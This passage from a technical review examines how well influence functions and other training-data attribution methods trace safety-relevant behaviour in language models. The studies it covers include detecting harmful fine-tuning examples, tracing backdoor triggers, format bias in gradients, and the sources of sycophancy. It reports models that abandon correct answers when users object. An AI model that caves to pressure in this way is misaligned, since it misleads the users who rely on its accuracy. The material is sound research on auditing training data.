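where $h$ is roughly the share of the curvature in the relevant direction that one copy supplies. In the example, $h = 1/2.1$ and the correction is 21. The correction is the same for every test prediction, so exact duplicates that conflict one at a time also conflict as a group.

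Influence scores can predict the wrong sign for the effect of removing a group of examples when removal helps through one direction in parameter space and harms through another. Suppose the scores predict that removing a group will improve safety by 0.03 through the first direction and worsen it by 0.02 through the second, for a net gain of 0.01. If the model's loss is quadratic and the group supplies 9% of the curvature in the first direction and 90% in the second, the actual effects are about 1.1 and 10 times the predicted ones, so removal worsens safety by about 0.17. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which the predicted and actual effects of groups had opposite signs for this reason.

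They did not find this to be typical of real data. They trained simple linear classifiers on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups from each, chosen by shared features, similar gradients, high influence or at random. Each group contained between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Rank correlations between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, although the predicted effects were usually too small.

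Some groups of training examples helped one objective while harming another. In a dataset of sentence pairs, crowdworkers' examples that improved the classifier on some genres of text made it worse on others. In a dataset about chemicals and diseases, each labeling rule gave only positive or only negative labels, so removing a widely used rule improved the classifier on one class and made it worse on the other.

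Koh and colleagues left open whether the pattern holds for neural networks. In a small network, Bae and colleagues found that the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed more data. Influence scores may therefore be more reliable for ranking groups than for predicting the size of their effects, but testing a claim about a particular group still requires removing that group.

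### Whether the method works on language models

The best-known negative result comes from *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Findings of EMNLP 2025). Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA and tested three estimators: the plain gradient product, LiSSA and DataInf, a fast approximation designed for LoRA. They compared these with a simpler method that matches examples by the similarity of the model's internal activations. The table shows how often the top-ranked training example for Llama was of the expected kind.

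| What the top example should be | Influence estimators | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, when 50% of the data is harmful | 93–95% | 98% |
| Harmful, when 8% of the data is harmful | 0.1–7% | 98% |
| The same emotion as the test sentence | 27–33% | 89% |
| The same grammatical transformation | 14–39% | 100% |
| The same type of arithmetic problem | 98–99% | 100% |
| The same backdoor trigger, out of five | 26–43% | 100% |

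The second row is the most troubling for safety screening. Fine-tuning on the benign examples alone left the model's compliance with harmful requests at 0.5%, while fine-tuning on the mixture raised it to 90%, so the 20 harmful examples clearly mattered. A randomly picked example would be harmful 8% of the time, but the top-ranked example from two of the estimators was harmful less than 1% of the time. A few benign examples with large gradients may have topped nearly every list. About 14% of the 20 highest-ranked examples were harmful, slightly better than chance.

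Redundancy may also have contributed. If any 19 of the harmful examples have the same effect as all 20, removing one has almost no effect, so even a perfect estimator of leave-one-out effects would not rank them highly. The tests also assume that the most similar examples are the most influential, but the comparison of WildGuard with EK-FAC on bad advice showed that this need not be true.

This does not explain all of the failures. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected, the examples chosen by activation similarity produced better models for emotions and grammatical transformations than those chosen by influence scores.

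The first of their three reasons for the poor results is that the curvature correction does almost nothing. A LoRA model's Hessian is close to zero in most directions, so once damping $\lambda$ is added, its inverse is nearly the identity matrix divided by $\lambda$. This would explain why estimators with and without the correction gave similar results. But the correction's effect also depends on which directions the gradients lie in. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the correction shrinks a gradient's component in a direction with curvature 10 by a factor of about 100 relative to a component in a direction with zero curvature. In the regression network in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, the objective's gradient lay almost entirely in curved directions.

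The second reason is that fine-tuning has no clear point of convergence, and the estimators' accuracy fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. The third is that parameter changes may not reflect behaviour. Fine-tuning on benign data and on harmful data moved Llama's parameters the same distance, 0.13, but its compliance with harmful requests changed by 0.24 percentage points after the benign data and 90.71 after the harmful data. Distance is therefore a poor guide to behaviour, but an influence score also depends on the direction of the change, because it multiplies the change by the gradient of the objective.

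In the 2026 paper *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues instead attributed much of the disagreement between methods to specification mismatch. In their backdoor test, TracIn's success depended on the surrogate. It is therefore too broad to claim either that influence functions work or that they fail on language models.

Other evaluations support this caution. *DATE-LM* (2025) compared attribution methods on selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased text, and tracing facts. No method was best on all three tasks, simpler methods were sometimes competitive, and results depended on the details of each test. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data. Reporting every method tried, including those that found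 nothing, makes this harder.

### Format mistaken for skill

Even when an arithmetic objective ranks arithmetic problems highly, the scores may reflect the form of the answers rather than the arithmetic. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated the two by rewriting five sets of questions, including GSM8K, in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, and structured text. The resulting 35 datasets include the same questions in different formats and different questions in the same format.

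In eight models from four families, after correction for noise, gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 for different questions in the same kind of format, but near zero for the same questions in different kinds of format. The data LESS selected showed a similar bias toward format. For MMLU, whose answers are single letters, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the full pool.

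The gradients may still predict correctly what training would do, because practice in the right format often does improve test scores. But a high score does not show that an example teaches the skill. Similarly, if arithmetic examples appear to conflict with safety examples, it would be wrong to conclude that learning arithmetic harms refusal when the real conflict is between short numerical answers and polite explanations. Kim and colleagues measured only gradient cosines, without a curvature correction, and did not retrain any models. Other estimators may be less sensitive to format.

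### One training run or many

Training on the same dataset with different random seeds produces a distribution of models, so a claim like "the model would refuse more often" wrongly assumes a single outcome. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* defines an example's influence as the difference between the distributions produced by training with and without it. This difference can be measured as a change in the mean, a change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the outcomes in one distribution would have to move to match the other.

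Suppose every model trained with a certain example refuses 80% of dangerous requests. Without the example, half refuse 60% and half refuse 100%. The mean is still 80%, so the example's influence on the mean is zero. But the standard deviation rises from 0 to 20 points, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is also 20 points. This matters to a developer who plans to train and release one model, because without the example that model could refuse only 60% of dangerous requests.

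In a small regression problem, the researchers found that one data point had the largest effect on the mean prediction. Removing its neighbour changed the mean only modestly but made the results of training much more variable. With handwritten digits, they used influence functions to choose examples whose removal should reduce the variance with little effect on the mean, and retraining confirmed the prediction. The method itself needs no retraining, because it applies the predicted parameter change to each of several trained models and compares the outcomes before and after.

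None of this describes a particular model that a company has already released. *MAGIC* (2025) points out that standard attribution methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, not how a specific model would have behaved if trained on different data. It proposes fixing all the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that only the example weights can change the result. Someone investigating why a released model gave a dangerous answer needs this kind of attribution, while someone choosing data for the next model needs the average or distribution of behaviour across training runs.

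### When there is no small set to find

Sorting examples by influence is most useful when a small part of the data causes a behaviour. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe a case where no small part seems to be responsible. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that the models answered correctly, then objected with replies such as "Are you sure?" OLMo-3-7B gave up its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO training and 32% afterwards.

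The preference data contain almost nothing that looks like this behaviour. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involve a user correcting a fact, and the model does not abandon a right answer in any of them. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones.

The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer. The large model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. A model trained on these pairs gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced this to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of models, the ratio between the rates at which the two answer-writing models gave in explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

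Blank and colleagues then looked for a subset of pairs responsible for the sycophancy. They used Goodfire's probe-based method, which had worked on a different behaviour, but removing as many as 60,000 pairs did not reduce the sycophancy. A second method scored pairs by how much a description of sycophancy changed the probabilities of the two answers. Training on its top 25,000 pairs gave almost the same result as training on a random 25,000, although the method had worked on another dataset.

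The study shows how influence functions could be accurate and still unhelpful, but not that they would fail, because neither method computes influence scores. Suppose 100,000 pairs each have an influence vector of $(+0.01, -0.01)$ on helpfulness and honesty. With a noise threshold of 0.7, none counts as conflicting, yet their scores add up to $(+1000, -1000)$. Noise would determine which pairs ranked highest. Averages over whole sources are more informative. If each score has independent noise of 0.35, the mean over 100,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.001, small enough to reveal the effect. Developers could compare these means for data written by different models.

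The amount of redundancy is also uncertain. Training on 75,000 random pairs from the more sycophantic half of the data matched training on the full dataset. Blank and colleagues infer that developers could remove more than 70% of the dataset without reducing the behaviour. That would follow only if most of the pairs they kept came from the same half.

Influence scores rank only the data that someone chose to score, so scoring the preference data alone can also miss the largest contribution if it came from an earlier stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, using three tests. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On a test in which users dispute the model's answers to mathematical and medical questions, OLMo 3 scored 60.5%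 before preference training and 63.8% after it. The two studies used different questions and objections, which may explain why one found a large increase and the other a small one. Both found that preference training slightly reduced this kind of sycophancy in Tülu 3.

### The least evidence for common claims

Evidence for a conflict should cover both objectives. The effect measured by retraining should also be larger than the variation between seeds and the effects of the random and large-gradient controls.

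| Claim | Least evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Pushing the current model away from this example would help safety and harm arithmetic. | Scores on both objectives, confirmed by a few further training steps or by solving for the PBRF |
| A model trained without this example would, on average, be safer but worse at arithmetic. | Repeated training with and without the example, averaged over enough seeds to detect the difference |
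| This released model would have been safer without the example. | Training again with the same starting parameters, data order and other random choices, changing only the example's weight |
| These 100 examples together cause the conflict. | Removing all 100 at once and retraining with several seeds |
| Each of the 100 examples conflicts. | A separate removal test for each example, since a group result cannot establish this |
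| The examples conflict because they teach arithmetic. | Versions that vary the arithmetic and the answer format separately, followed by retraining |
| Influence scores work on language models. | Accurate predictions of retraining for a named model, estimator, surrogate and type of removal, with better results than simple alternatives |
| Influence scores fail on language models. | Poor predictions across many models and estimators, when the scores and the retraining test measure the same quantity |
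| A small set of examples is responsible. | A much larger effect from removing that set than from removing random sets of the same size |
| The behaviour is spread across the data. | Similar effects from many separate random subsets, and no special subset found by several methods that work on known cases |
| The behaviour comes from preference training. | Measurements before and after that stage on several tests, and a comparison run with different preference data |
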